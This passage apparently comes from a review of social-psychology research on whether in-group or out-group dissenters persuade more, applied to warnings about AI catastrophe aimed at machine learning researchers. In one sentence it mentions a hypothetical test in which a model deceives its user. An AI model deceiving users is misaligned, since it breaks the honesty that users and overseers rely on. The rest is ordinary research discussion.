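The simulation is weaker support than it first appears. Jung and Bramson started with the rare opinion at 1%, but the rebalancing rule gave it to roughly another 24% of the population in the first step, before repeated encounters could persuade anyone. They found that a rare opinion's chance of winning rose roughly in line with its initial share, so the rules gave it no special advantage. Because every neighbour belonged to the in-group and no opinion could threaten the group, the simulation did not test leniency.

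### Matters of taste and matters of fact

Most experiments on minority influence over attitudes have used subjective issues, on which people can disagree without anyone being wrong. Alvaro and Crano argue that outsiders are at their greatest disadvantage on these issues. For example, a wine club that prefers dry wine has no need to settle its differences with a club that likes sweet wine. Its members expect outsiders to have different tastes, and may even enjoy the difference. But they have a reason to listen if one of their own members starts to praise sweet wine.

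On objective issues, which have a right answer, people want to know whether they are correct. Agreement within the group is less reassuring on these issues because its members may share the same blind spot. If a laboratory measures the boiling point of a new compound and a rival laboratory gets a different figure, the rival's figure is useful because the rival does not share the first laboratory's habits and loyalties. Alvaro and Crano propose that outsiders lose some of their disadvantage in such cases and may even become more persuasive than insiders. They advise out-group dissenters to stress that their claims are factual and to keep the majority from treating them as opinions.

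The evidence for this is mixed. Wood reports that a majority's agreement has a strong effect on personal preferences and a weaker one on judgments of objective stimuli, which suggests that people rely less on their group when there is a fact to get right. But Barnum and Markovsky's colour task also had a right answer, and participants still deferred more to a partner with the same taste in painting. They could not see the answer, so they may have had no way to use an outsider's independence. An outside opinion is most useful as a check when people can compare it with the evidence.

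Butera and colleagues also describe the model's treatment of objective issues rather differently. In their summary, an in-group minority prompts people to think more widely about an objective task, particularly when they do not hold strong opinions about it. Outsiders generally have no influence, but they may have a delayed effect if the audience does not dislike them and their arguments are strong. The two descriptions are compatible if insiders are better at getting people to think about a question and outsiders are better at confirming an answer, but these two roles would need to be tested separately.

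### A researcher who warns her colleagues

No published experiment appears to have tested the leniency contract on machine learning researchers, so its implications for them are predictions. Suppose a machine learning researcher tells unworried colleagues that their work could end in catastrophe. If they saw her as one of their own and did not feel that she was attacking the field, they would listen politely, raise fewer objections than they would to an outsider and continue to respect her. Few would say that they now expect a catastrophe. Some would become more favourable to related proposals she had not mentioned, such as compulsory testing before release or government regulation. If their views on those changed enough, they might also become more worried about catastrophe months later.

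The prediction changes if her colleagues hear the warning as an attack on the field's reason for existing. Researchers can respond to a claim that current tests miss dangerous behaviour by doing their work better, but many would have to stop their work to meet a demand that nobody build more capable systems. The model predicts that they would argue against the demand and think less of the person making it. If the Study 3 result applies here, feeling threatened could also make them more receptive to colleagues who defend the majority's position.

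A dissenter can also break her side of the contract by refusing to accept that the group will not change. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and published his warning, so he had plainly not accepted this. His former colleagues might therefore be less lenient with him than with someone who raised the same concern at a team meeting and then went back to work.

Machine learning researchers also have more at stake than students reading about gay soldiers. Their salaries and reputations may depend on the work that the warning calls into question, and the context/comparison model predicts that people in that position will follow their in-group majority. Similarly, Martin and Hewstone found that people gave less thought to a minority when its proposal would leave them worse off. A warning that leads to better tests may therefore get a fuller hearing than one that leads to less research.

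It is harder to predict which neighbouring opinions would move. Researchers would probably see at once that regulation and testing are connected to catastrophe, and might resist on those issues too, so as not to side with the dissenter. But in Pérez and Mugny's study, an in-group minority's case for abortion made readers more liberal about contraception, so an obvious link does not always cause resistance. Alvaro and Crano avoided the problem by measuring attitudes that their participants had not noticed were linked to the message. The equivalent among machine learning researchers could be something that nobody thinks of as a safety issue, and finding it would take a survey of their attitudes.

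Whether an outsider could do better depends partly on whether the audience sees the question as one of fact or opinion. The debate about AI involves both facts and values, because AI either will or won't cause a catastrophe, though nobody can look up the answer in advance, and people must also judge how much risk is acceptable. On Alvaro and Crano's account, a rationalist blogger would do best with claims that researchers can check, such as a test they can run themselves in which a model deceives its user. The blogger would do worst if the researchers replied that everyone has their own estimate of the danger, because they would then be treating a question of fact as a matter of opinion.

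All these predictions assume that the audience already disagrees with the warning. Alvaro and Crano exclude people who are forming an attitude for the first time, saying the usual rules do not apply to them. The predictions may therefore not cover many machine learning researchers, since few in the survey described earlier knew basic AI safety terms. People who have never considered the question have no settled opinion to defend, so they do not need a leniency contract to listen.

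Anyone running a test would first have to find out, as Alvaro and Crano did, which opinions researchers tend to hold together, and would have to question the same people again weeks or months later. A single written message would still be very different from working life, where colleagues answer back and meet the dissenter again the next day. Prislin notes that in research on groups whose members do interact, newcomers sometimes change how existing members behave. A study that measured only attitudes would miss the change in a researcher who still dismissed the danger of catastrophe but had started running more safety tests.

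## Double minorities, and when an outside dissenter does better

A dissenter from outside the group has no leniency contract to rely on. Anne Maass and Russell Clark compared double minorities, who differ from their audience in both group and opinion, with dissenters who differ only in opinion. Double minorities generally had less influence. But in several experiments, most of them by Gabriel Mugny and Juan Antonio Pérez, outsiders had as much influence as insiders or more.

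### The double minority penalty

In 1982, Maass, Clark and Haberkorn confronted men who had fairly conservative opinions on abortion with a minority that held liberal ones. Half of the men faced a minority of other men, and the rest faced a minority of women. Mugny and Pérez report that the women had less influence and that the men suspected them of arguing in their own interest.

Self-interest could explain the penalty without any bias against outsiders. People who stand to gain from a claim have a reason to make it even if it is false, so listeners may find them less credible. If that is the whole explanation, an outsider with nothing to gain should do as well as a member of the group. But listeners may also resist because agreeing would mean identifying with a group that is not theirs, which would put even a disinterested outsider at a disadvantage. According to Mugny and Pérez, later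 studies by Clark and Maass favoured identification as the more general explanation. Alvaro and Crano conclude that out-group minorities are considerably less effective than in-group ones, citing Clark and Maass's 1988 study of attitudes to homosexuality, among others.

Mugny, Kaiser and Papastamou found a similar penalty in Switzerland in 1981, a few days before voters rejected a proposal to give foreign workers more rights. Nearly 400 Swiss participants read a text in favour of foreigners, which used either "We Swiss" or "We foreigners" and was otherwise the same. They thought the foreign authors more aggressive and more self-interested than the Swiss authors. The Swiss version also changed opinions more straight after reading. Over the next two weeks, however, participants who had read the foreigners' version moved further towards its position, provided that it appealed to humanitarian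 values rather than making a more political case. Because the foreigners' version had less influence at first, this later gain does not show that it became more persuasive than the Swiss version.

The penalty also depends on who will see the answers. When the pupils in Robin Martin's school experiments put their answers in a ballot box, the in-group source lost its advantage and the outside source did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant.

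Low credibility may reduce indirect influence less than it reduces open agreement. In an experiment on preferences for coloured patterns, Mugny and Pérez compared participants' opinions of an unconventional source with how much it influenced them. Those who found the source credible and likeable tended to adopt its preference. Indirect influence, measured as a greater liking for complex black-and-white figures, was stronger among those who saw the source as progressive, eccentric and even incompetent.

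### A case for abortion, from women or from men

In a 1985 experiment, Pérez gave young women in Spain, where abortion was still illegal, a text that called for it to be legal and free. He told some that a minority of women had written it and others that a minority of men had. He told a third group only that a minority had written it. He then measured opinions on abortion and on contraception, which the text did not mention.

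| Supposed authors | Change on abortion | Change on contraception | How readers saw the authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minority, sex not stated | Little | More liberal | Feminist, flexible, tolerant |
| A minority of women | Little | Little | Feminist, rigid, self-interested, extremist |
| A minority of men | Much more favourable | Little | Not feminist, very positive |

The women's text persuaded readers on neither issue, while the men's text won open support. Belonging to the same group as their readers seems to have hurt the women, since readers judged the same arguments more harshly when they knew other women had made them.

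Male advocates did better than female ones in both experiments, although this result looks like the reverse of what Maass, Clark and Haberkorn found. Both men and women were more influenced by men than by women on abortion. Readers of both sexes may have thought that men had less to gain from legal abortion. Mugny and Pérez also suggest that the young women may have seen men as socially superior, in which case the women's agreement was closer to compliance. Either explanation could account for the results in both countries without any effect of shared group membership.

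In *Paradoxical effects of categorization in minority influence*, Pérez and Mugny (1987) told the schoolgirls whether the minority behind the text was female or male, and whether most women or most men rejected its claims. The girls' views on abortion moved less when most women opposed the text, and more when either the minority or its opponents were men.

Accounts of the contraception results differ. Alvaro and Crano credit the in-group minority with the change, but Pérez and Mugny report that it appeared when the minority and the majority belonged to different groups, with women arguing against men or men against women. They suggest that a division between the sexes made the minority's position stand out as a real alternative. Both accounts could be right if the women's text had its greatest effect when men opposed it. In that case, an in-group dissenter's indirect influence depends partly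 on which group the majority belongs to.

Alvaro and Crano's review is also inconsistent about the men's text. It reports that direct change was greater when the source was male, but later describes the out-group minority as having little influence on either issue. The 1987 experiment is therefore weaker evidence for an outsider advantage than its title suggests.

### Dissociation theory

Mugny and Pérez developed dissociation theory to explain why minorities sometimes convert people and sometimes have no influence. Moscovici had argued that people respond to a majority by comparing themselves with its members, and to a minority by examining the issue. Mugny and Pérez argue that people facing a minority consider both whether its claim might be true and what agreeing would imply about themselves. Butera and colleagues explain that accepting a minority's view can feel like accepting the bad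 qualities people associate with that minority. If that worry takes over, people concentrate on keeping their distance from the minority and do not examine its claim.

People usually worry more about being associated with a dissenter's views when the dissenter belongs to their own group. Suppose a surgeon fears that a colleague's belief in homeopathy will make patients think surgeons believe in it too. When he argues that hospital appointments are too short, she may be so intent on distancing herself from him that she never considers whether he is right. A homeopath from outside the hospital could make the same argument without raising that fear, because nobody would mistake the surgeon for a homeopath. Wood and colleagues similarly argued in 1996 that people resist minorities partly to set themselves apart from groups they look down on.

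The theory is named for the idea that people can consider the claim properly only if they dissociate it from the threat to their identity. Mugny and Pérez call that threat an identification conflict, and derive four outcomes from how strong it is and whether people still manage to examine the issue.

| Identification conflict | Do people examine the issue? | Direct influence | Indirect influence |
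|---|---|---|---|
| Very strong | No | No | No |
| Moderate | No | Yes | No |
| Very strong | Yes | No | Yes |
| Moderate | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Together, the four rows cover every possible result. Mugny and Pérez write that "everything appears to be possible", though some patterns are more common than others. The theory is therefore testable only if researchers establish how threatening the minority is before measuring its influence.

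Mugny, Pérez and colleagues in Barcelona did this in 1986 by manipulating the threat. They gave young men and women a text in favour of abortion. Beforehand, they told some participants that a sociological study had found many similarities between their school and the minority, and asked them to pick out the shared characteristics. They also reminded some participants that the Catholic Church opposed abortion, and told others that the Church considered supporters of abortion immoral, irresponsible and selfish.

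After the mild reminder, the supposed similarities made little difference. After the harsh condemnation, participants who had not gone through the similarities became more liberal about contraception, while those who had were not influenced on either issue. This is good evidence that shared identity can make a minority less persuasive when it is in disgrace. It is less direct evidence that outsiders have an advantage, because the researchers did not present the minority as an outside group to the participants who had not gone through the similarities.

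### Insiders with a bad image

In *The effects of ingroup-outgroup membership on minority influence*, Martin (1992) compared minorities from inside and outside the participants' own group. He sorted participants into groups on a trivial basis, so neither group had an obvious interest in the issue. In his first experiment, the in-group minority had significantly more influence than the out-group minority. In the second, he gave one group a good image and the other a bad one, and the minority from the group with the good image had more influence, even when that was the out-group.

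In an earlier version that Mugny and Pérez describe, Martin told participants that, according to previous research, members of one group tended to be friendly, reliable and intelligent and members of the other tended not to be. Mugny and Pérez think participants were eager to distance themselves from a group with a bad reputation, even though it was their own. But people have good reason to trust a source they believe is reliable and intelligent, whatever group it belongs to. Martin's results show that an insider's advantage can disappear if the insider's group has a bad reputation, but not that this happens because the insider threatens anyone's identity.

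Another experiment by Pérez and Mugny, from 1986, fits the theory less well. Young people read a text in favour of abortion, attributed to a minority of either young people or adults. Beforehand, they described supporters of abortion by choosing traits from a list that was either all flattering or all unflattering. The adult minority had direct influence after the flattering list, much as Martin's results would suggest. But the young minority had most influence after the unflattering list, and that influence was on opinions about contraception.

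Under dissociation theory, people should have found a disreputable in-group minority too threatening to consider. Mugny and Pérez explain the result by saying that people think harder when a source's group and image clash, as when a member of their own group has a bad reputation or an outsider has a good one. That may be right, but it differs from their explanation of the Barcelona results, and they do not specify how bad an insider's image must be before people stop thinking and keep their distance.

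### Does threat decide who does better?

Quiamzade, Mugny and colleagues proposed a way to reconcile dissociation theory with self-categorization theory. As Butera and colleagues summarise it, insiders have more influence when agreeing with them poses little threat to a person's identity, and outsiders have more when the threat is high. Agreeing with extreme feminists posed little threat to David and Turner's feminist participants, so the in-group minority had more influence. Agreeing with a minority of women who supported legal abortion was more threatening to pupils at an all-girls Spanish school, so the out-group minority had more influence.

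These two studies differed in much besides threat, including country, topic and how the researchers defined the groups. The judgment that one was more threatening also came after the results were known. The Swiss experiment offers a better comparison because Mugny, Kaiser and Papastamou recorded participants' attitudes before giving them the text. They told participants that foreigners made up about 16% of the population, asked what percentage would be desirable, and compared those who chose 16% or more with those who chose 12% or less.

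Participants who were comfortable with the number of foreigners were more willing to accept the message from the Swiss minority than from foreigners. Those who wanted fewer foreigners thought much better of the Swiss authors than of the foreign ones, yet reacted less badly to the message when it came from foreigners. These participants could expect foreigners to speak up for foreigners. But Mugny and Pérez explain that, for them, being Swiss meant protecting Switzerland from immigration, so a Swiss group that argued for the opposite called that identity into question.

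This fits the proposed reconciliation well, since people who probably found the same text more or less threatening reacted to it differently. But Mugny and his colleagues inferred the threat from participants' attitudes and didn't measure it. The result also shows only that outsiders can meet less resistance, because reacting less negatively to the foreigners is not the same as agreeing with them.

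The threat may also depend on whether a dissenter speaks for a group or only for herself. In *Categorización e influencia minoritaria* (1985), Pérez and Mugny asked female pupils to read a text that blamed individuals, and women in particular, for pollution. The author was either male or female, and the text represented either the general opinion of the author's sex or one person's view. In their 1991 book, Mugny and Pérez report that texts representing the general opinion had strong indirect influence and those representing one person's view had almost none, regardless of the author's sex.

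Pérez and Mugny had predicted that an outsider's influence would be mainly indirect, but they found that whether the text represented a group mattered more than which group it represented. They had also assumed that siding with a minority is generally harder when it comes from another group. Under dissociation theory, the opposite is true of minorities that people look down on, so the theory's predictions depend heavily on knowing in advance which minorities those are.

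### When a team expects the outsider to disagree

Phillips (2003), in *The effects of categorically based expectations on minority influence*, gives a reason, unrelated to stigma, why outsiders can do better. People expect members of their own social category to agree with them and others to disagree. Phillips calls a group congruent when its members fit that expectation, and incongruent when someone disagrees with a majority that includes both members of her own category and outsiders.

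In the first study, participants read scenarios, and Phillips measured their emotional reactions and how capable they thought the group was. In the second, she simulated work teams of two in-group members and one outsider, and examined their performance and the dissenter's influence on them. People responded best when the outsider disagreed, even when what set the outsider apart had nothing to do with the task. Phillips concludes that out-group dissenters may have more influence than in-group ones when diverse groups make decisions.

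John Turner also thought that people expect outsiders to disagree, but he concluded that they can therefore dismiss what outsiders say. The difference may be that a reader can put a leaflet aside, whereas a team that has to reach a decision must deal with an objection. In a team, an outsider's objection may be easier to discuss because the others don't also have to work out why one of their own disagrees with them. Phillips's outsider was also a member of the team, and so was less of an outsider than the people who wrote the texts Mugny's participants read.

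### Rationalists addressing machine learning researchers

A rationalist or effective altruist who warns unconvinced machine learning researchers about catastrophe is a double minority if the researchers see the speaker as an outsider. Based on Maass and Clark's studies, we would expect such a speaker to change fewer minds than an insider with the same warning. The researchers might also suspect self-interest if they think the speaker's salary or standing depends on the danger being real. If self-interest were the only problem, an unpaid blogger could avoid this disadvantage. But if it matters more whether the researchers identify with the speaker, as Clark and Maass came to believe, the blogger would still be at a disadvantage.

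Dissociation theory also predicts an advantage for the outsider. A researcher can accept a rationalist's argument that a training method rewards deception without worrying that people will see machine learning researchers as doomsayers. The same argument might be harder to accept from a colleague whom the field already sees as an embarrassment. A researcher known to be an effective altruist could be in that position, because they have enough in common with the audience to reflect badly on it. If worrying about catastrophe became respectable in machine learning, such a colleague would embarrass the field less, and insiders should regain their advantage.

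The best messenger may therefore depend on the researcher. If researchers respond as the Swiss participants did, those who are already somewhat worried would be more receptive to a colleague. Those who think a serious researcher can't worry about catastrophe might resist an outsider less than a colleague, even though they would still think more highly of the colleague. An average across both groups would hide this difference.

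An insider could also lose the advantage if colleagues attribute the warning to personality. In one version of the Swiss experiment, Mugny and his colleagues asked participants to infer the authors' personality traits from the text, as if those traits explained what the authors had written. The Swiss minority then had no more influence than the foreign one. Participants also saw the Swiss authors as more rigid and intolerant than when the task did not mention personality. Machine learning researchers might react the same way to a former colleague's warning if they attributed it to burnout or an anxious temperament.

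Most outside warnings reach researchers as essays, books or talks, which they can ignore. Phillips's findings apply more directly to an effective altruist who joins a team that must decide whether a model is safe to release. The rest of the team would probably expect that person to bring up the risk of catastrophe, and might find the objection easier to discuss than if it came from one of the engineers who built the model.

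## How large and how reliable the in-group advantage is

Insiders have persuaded much better than outsiders in some experiments on dissent, about as well in others, and sometimes worse. To test the claim that insiders persuade far more, we need the average difference across these experiments and a measure of how much individual results vary around it. Nobody appears to have published either figure for in-group and out-group minorities, but pooled results from experiments on related questions give some idea of how large the advantage could be.

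### What the 97 experiments compared

The main synthesis of research on minority influence, a 1994 meta-analysis of 97 experiments by Wood and colleagues, gives no figure for the in-group advantage. It compared minorities with majorities and with control groups that received no message. The abstract includes no comparison of in-group with out-group minorities, and Wood mentions none in her 1996 and 2000 summaries of the work.

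Wood and colleagues report that people who received a minority's message agreed with it on the disputed issue slightly to moderately more than people who received no message, both in public and in private. If the average effect of minorities is this modest, insiders can have a large effect only if outsiders have very little. For example, if the average were 0.3 standard deviations and half of the minorities were insiders, insiders could average 0.6 only if outsiders averaged zero.

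The closest comparison of insiders and outsiders comes from Wood and colleagues, who found a gap between direct and indirect influence for minorities with an unusual social identity but not for those defined only by a percentage. The unusual groups included gay students and an international feminist group that organised "Take Back the Night" marches, and most participants probably saw them as outsiders. But these groups were also stigmatised, and participants might not have resisted a more ordinary outsider, such as a student from a neighbouring university. The experiments may have differed in other ways too, because Wood and colleagues compared separate studies.

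Researchers also interpret the gap between direct and indirect influence differently. Wood and colleagues attribute it to resistance. Butera and colleagues see it as a stronger form of conversion, and argue that researchers who define minorities only by numbers may miss conversion because they have removed the social conflict that helps produce it. The gap alone can't show which view is right, because it widens both when direct influence falls and when indirect influence rises. On either view, an unusual identity loses a dissenter open support, but if Butera and colleagues are right, it may also make people think.

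Wood and colleagues found that minorities that people perceived as especially consistent were especially influential. An outsider can be as consistent as an insider, and may find it easier if they have no colleagues pressing them to compromise.

### When the audience cares about the group

In 1996, Wood and colleagues tested whether a group's influence depends on how much its members care about belonging. In the first of two experiments, they told students at Texas A&M University that a large Gallup survey had found a view opposed to their own. They told some students that the survey covered "American Aggies", the university's American students, who supposedly made up 87% of the student body, and others that it covered foreign students.

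Wood and colleagues chose statements that people could read in more than one way, such as "I would not approve of a friend who took illegal drugs". In a preliminary study, 69% of students took "would not approve" to mean staying friends without condoning the drug use, and 31% took it to mean something harsher, such as ending the friendship or going to the authorities. In the main experiment, students who saw being an Aggie as an important part of their identity moved towards the majority's view by interpreting the statement in a way that made that view seem reasonable. Students who considered the group irrelevant to themselves did not move.

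The size of this difference is hard to judge because Wood and colleagues analysed only 90 of their 198 participants. They left out 98 who rated the group as moderately relevant to them, and ten who missed the source of the view, its content, or both. Comparing people at the two ends of a scale gives a larger difference than comparing typical people would.

In the second experiment, students learned that a minority group held an opinion similar to their own. Those who defined themselves partly by not being like that group moved away from the opinion. A machine learning researcher who takes pride in not being a rationalist might similarly become less worried about AI after learning that rationalists are worried. Any measured gap between insiders and outsiders would then reflect both how far insiders moved people toward a view and how far outsiders moved them away from it.

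### How much the choice of messenger matters in general

Wilson and Sherrell (1993), in *Source effects in communication and persuasion research*, pooled experiments on persuasion in general that varied the source of a message, for example by attributing it to an expert or a non-expert. Among studies with significant findings, the source explained an average of 9% of the variance in participants' responses. The difference between experts and non-experts explained 16%, more than any other source characteristic.

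These percentages are easier to compare with other results when converted to the effect size *d*. The share of variance explained is the square of the correlation *r*, and for two groups of equal size *d* = 2*r*/√(1 − *r*²). Nine percent corresponds to a correlation of 0.3 and a *d* of about 0.63, and 16% corresponds to a correlation of 0.4 and a *d* of about 0.87. By convention, psychologists call a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

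These figures are inflated because the average leaves out every study that found no significant effect. Expertise also has a strong effect, which complicates any comparison between machine learning researchers and outsiders. Researchers usually have both more expertise and shared group membership, and only an experiment that varies the two separately can tell their effects apart.

In *Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) found much weaker support for an advantage from shared membership. They pooled eight American experiments with 6,139 observations. In six, canvassers talked with voters door to door about transgender people, undocumented immigrants or abortion. In the other two, untrained Democrats and Republicans talked by video call, and the researchers measured whether they became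 less hostile to the opposing party. People were paired at random or nearly at random.

For each experiment, Broockman and colleagues estimated how much a conversation changed attitudes when the two people shared a characteristic and when they did not. In the canvassing experiments, conversations moved attitudes by about 0.10 standard deviations on average. Matching by race added 0.007 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.06. Matching by gender or age made no meaningful difference either. In a small survey of academics and campaign practitioners, 80% had expected canvassers to do better with voters of their own race.

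The data are more limited for people who share several characteristics. Only 5% of pairs matched on race, gender and age together, so Broockman and colleagues could not rule out a large benefit for those pairs.

They explain the result by the effort a conversation demands. People tend to rely on who is speaking when they aren't thinking hard, but someone who has to answer a canvasser's questions must think about the issue. Butera and colleagues describe a related proposal about minorities by Martin and Hewstone. When a topic matters little to people, they side with the majority without examining the arguments. When it matters a great deal, they examine the arguments whether a majority or a minority makes them. The source affects how much they think only when the topic matters moderately. On either account, a machine learning researcher who works through a technical argument about her own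 field should be less swayed by who wrote it than someone who has only read the headline.

A voter of the same race as a canvasser may still see the canvasser as a political outsider, and race may have little to do with the opinion under discussion. In Wyer's experiment, shared party made a difference only on the issue tied to party politics. Broockman and colleagues' results on demographic matching are therefore good evidence that not every shared characteristic makes a speaker more persuasive, but weaker evidence about groups defined by their opinions or work.

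### Small groups and missing results

Most experiments on in-group and out-group dissenters were far smaller than those Broockman and colleagues pooled. Each of Wyer's averages came from about a dozen students, and Alvaro and Crano's second and third studies had 78 and 66 participants in total. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. In a small experiment, only a large difference can meet this standard.

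| People in each of two groups | Smallest observed *d* that is significant | Chance of a significant result if the true *d* is 0.2 | Chance if the true *d* is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.85 | 8% | 22% |
| 20 | 0.64 | 9% | 34% |
| 50 | 0.40 | 17% | 70% |
| 400 | 0.14 | 81% | nearly 100% |

Suppose the true in-group advantage is 0.2 and many researchers test it with 20 people in each group. About nine in ten will find nothing significant, and those who do find a significant in-group advantage will all report one of at least 0.64, more than three times the true figure. If journals publish mainly significant results, readers will see a consistent and fairly large effect. The average of 0.63 that follows from Wilson and Sherrell's analysis is about what we would expect if the true effect were much smaller and the experiments were this size.

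Even a real effect is hard to measure precisely with small groups. Wyer's *d* of 1.70 is the largest difference between insiders and outsiders reported so far, but with twelve students in each group, its 95% interval would run from about 0.8 to 2.6.

Researchers in this field also had many measures of influence to choose from, which gave them many chances to find an effect. A study with four unrelated measures has about a 19% chance of at least one significant result even if the minority had no influence. The chance is lower when the measures are related, as they usually are here. But the in-group advantage has appeared on different measures in different experiments, so it is hard to know which results would replicate.

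Pooling experiments does not solve these problems if the unsuccessful ones were never published. A meta-analysis of only the published studies can give a precise but inflated estimate of the effect.

### Which findings others could repeat

The most striking evidence for hidden conversion came from the after-image experiments that Moscovici and Personnaz published in 1980. Two attempts to repeat them appeared in the same journal issue. Doms and Van Avermaet found that after-images shifted towards red-purple whether a majority or a minority had called the slide green. Sorrentino, King and Leo, who tested only minority influence, found the shift only among participants who were suspicious of the experiment. Both results suggested that participants simply looked harder at the slide after hearing a strange answer.

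Robin Martin tested this explanation in 1995. Much of the original blue slide's light was in the green part of the spectrum, so people who looked harder at it might well see more green. Martin reasoned that with a pure blue slide, greater attention should shift the after-image in the opposite direction. It did, whether the confederate supposedly spoke for a majority or a minority. In five more studies, published in 1998, he found that the shift with a slide like the original occurred with both kinds of source, was stronger in suspicious participants, and grew over successive trials.

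These replications do not undermine the attitude experiments. Butera and colleagues report that Martin, Hewstone and others found that opinions formed under a minority's influence lasted longer, resisted counterarguments better and predicted behaviour better than opinions formed under a majority's. But these studies compared minorities with majorities, so they do not show whether insiders or outsiders produce stronger opinions.

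Conformity to a majority has replicated better. FORRT's *Conformity*, a chapter from an organisation that teaches reproducible research, treats the Bern experiment by Franzen and Mader as a close replication of Asch. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) pooled 133 studies that used Asch's line task in 17 countries and found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. Even an effect that replicates may therefore change in size over time, which is a reason for caution about applying figures from Spanish schoolgirls in the 1980s to machine learning researchers now.

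Wood adds that Bond and Smith found no more agreement in public than in private. Dominic Abrams and colleagues had found that privacy reduced an in-group's influence and increased an out-group's, so the two changes could cancel out in an average over both kinds of majority.

Evidence is also mixed on whether groups punish their own dissenters, which could cancel out an insider's advantage. Tata, Anthony and colleagues pooled 23 studies in *Proportionate group size and rejection of the deviate* and found a strong tendency for groups to reject a dissenting member more when the dissenter's faction was smaller. A lone machine learning researcher who warns of catastrophe should therefore expect more rejection than one of twenty who do. Membership does not protect a dissenter from rejection, although the studies do not show whether an outsider would face more or less.

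Some psychologists argue for a "black sheep effect", in which people judge a bad member of their own group more harshly than an equally bad outsider because the member reflects on them. Dissociation theory depends on a similar idea, since it predicts that people will distance themselves from an embarrassing insider. Bonetto, Carsel and colleagues (2023), in *Group Membership and Deviance Punishment*, point out that textbooks present the black sheep effect as robust although many of the experiments behind it were tiny. One had 37 participants in four groups, and another had 28 in two.

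Bonetto and colleagues ran six experiments in the United States and France with 1,132 participants, aiming for at least 50 in each condition. American participants read about a fight started by either American or foreign basketball fans. French participants judged a homophobic or arrogant person who did or did not share their age group or nationality. Participants judged insiders and outsiders almost identically, with a pooled *d* of −0.01 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.06).

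That interval is probably too narrow. Two groups totalling 1,132 people would normally give an interval of about 0.12 on either side of the estimate, and Bonetto and colleagues seem to have counted several ratings by the same person as separate evidence. Even the wider interval rules out anything close to a medium effect. However, Bonetto and colleagues did not copy the original experiments, and they did not preregister their own by publishing their plans in advance. The deviants were also brawlers and bigots who were not trying to persuade anyone. The result weakens one reason to expect colleagues to punish an insider who dissents, but it does not show that they would listen to her.

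### What "far more persuasive" could mean

The size of the advantage could mean the absolute difference that an insider makes. Suppose that 30% of an audience would call the risk of AI catastrophe serious after an outsider's warning, and that opinions follow a bell curve. If the same warning from an insider did better by a *d* of 0.2, the figure would be about 37%. It would be about 54% with a *d* of 0.63, an average messenger effect among significant studies, and about 88% with Wyer's 1.70. An advantage as large as Wyer's has appeared where the source was a political party and the issue divided the parties. Nobody has shown that a lone dissenter gains as much from belonging to the group.

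"Far more persuasive" could also refer to a ratio. If half of the canvassers in Broockman and colleagues' analysis had matched their voters by race, the top of the interval would mean that matched conversations moved attitudes by 0.13 standard deviations and the others by 0.07. The matched canvassers would then be almost twice as persuasive, but the difference would still be only 0.06 standard deviations. When most messages change few minds, small differences can produce large ratios, so a claim that insiders are three times as persuasive means little without the size of the outsider's effect.

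People may also call a critic persuasive when they mean that the critic is well received. Research on the intergroup sensitivity effect, the finding that people receive criticism of their group worse from an outsider than from a member, is mainly about how critics are received. In the Swiss experiment on foreigners' rights, some participants liked the Swiss authors better but resisted their message more. A machine learning researcher could likewise be far better received than a rationalist blogger without changing more minds.

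The in-group advantage cannot yet be called a general law. It varies so much with the issue, the setting and the reputation of the insider's group that a single average, even if someone calculated one, would be a poor forecast for any particular audience. A survey comparing the same AI warning from an insider and an outsider would need about 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an advantage of 0.2 standard deviations, many times more than most of the experiments behind the claim had.

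## How groups react to criticism from outsiders

Most of the dissenters in the experiments on minority influence argued for an unpopular view, such as legal abortion, without accusing their readers of anything. Someone who tells Australians that they are racist is criticizing the audience itself. Someone who warns machine learning researchers that they are building something dangerous does both, making a claim about AI that many of them reject and accusing them of putting people at risk. A researcher could come to believe the claim and still resent the accusation, or forgive the critic and still think the danger is remote.

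### The same words from a different speaker

In *It's OK if we say it, but you can't*, Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson (2002) gave Australians a script in which a speaker either criticised or praised Australia. Some participants read that the speaker was Australian, and others that the speaker was foreign. Participants tolerated the Australian's criticism surprisingly well but became defensive when a foreigner made it. The speaker's nationality made no such difference to praise. The researchers found the same pattern when the group was university students, and called it the intergroup sensitivity effect.

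Hornsey and his colleague Imani later showed Australians an interview in which the speaker called them intolerant of Asians, racist towards Aboriginal people and uncultured. The University of Queensland's *It's ok if we say it, but no-one else can* (2004) reports that most participants agreed with an Australian speaker, and only 5% strongly disagreed. When the speaker was English, half strongly disagreed and few agreed. Some participants may have been defending their country rather than reporting what they privately believed.

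A more representative sample gave a more modest difference. Adelman and Verkuyten (2019), in *Rules of engagement*, told 808 ethnic Dutch adults about a man in Gouda, called either Johan Kok or Yusuf Hamdi, who had put up a poster about the country's difficulties in receiving refugees. The poster read either "The Dutch are the problem" or "Refugees are the problem". On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement that the Dutch were the problem averaged 3.75 when the poster was Kok's and 2.92 when it was Hamdi's. That is a *d* of a little over 0.5, so about a third of participants would agree with Hamdi more than the average participant agreed with Kok.

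### Doubts about motive and doubts about knowledge

Hornsey and Imani tested whether people discount foreign critics because foreigners know less about the country. They varied how well the critic knew Australia, and participants were just as defensive towards foreigners who had lived and worked there for several years as towards those who had never visited. Hornsey concluded that people suspect an outsider's motives, assuming that a fellow member criticises the group to improve it and an outsider does so to damage it.

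Insiders can lose this benefit of the doubt. Adelman and Verkuyten report that people are less open to criticism from a member who seems to lack experience of the group, and that criticism from a member with only a weak connection to it is received no better than an outsider's.

Good arguments may not help outsiders either. *Shooting the messenger* (Esposo, Hornsey and Spoor, 2013) varied the quality of the argument and found that it affected how people responded to insiders but not to outsiders. This resembles Diane Mackie's finding that people read their own group's message closely and respond to its strengths, but in the 2013 study the message criticized the group.

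Adelman and Verkuyten give knowledge a larger role. In their third experiment, participants agreed 0.53 points less with a man who criticised the other group than with one who criticised his own. They used mediation analysis to estimate how much of this difference passed through other ratings. About 0.28 points passed through how constructive participants thought the criticism was, and 0.18 through how well informed they thought the critic was.

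The two results conflict less than they seem to, because experience may not make someone seem knowledgeable. A foreigner can live in Australia for years and still seem ill informed to Australians. The mediation figures are also weaker evidence than Hornsey and Imani's comparison, because Adelman and Verkuyten did not assign the ratings at random. Someone who already disagrees with a poster is likely to call it unhelpful and its owner ignorant.

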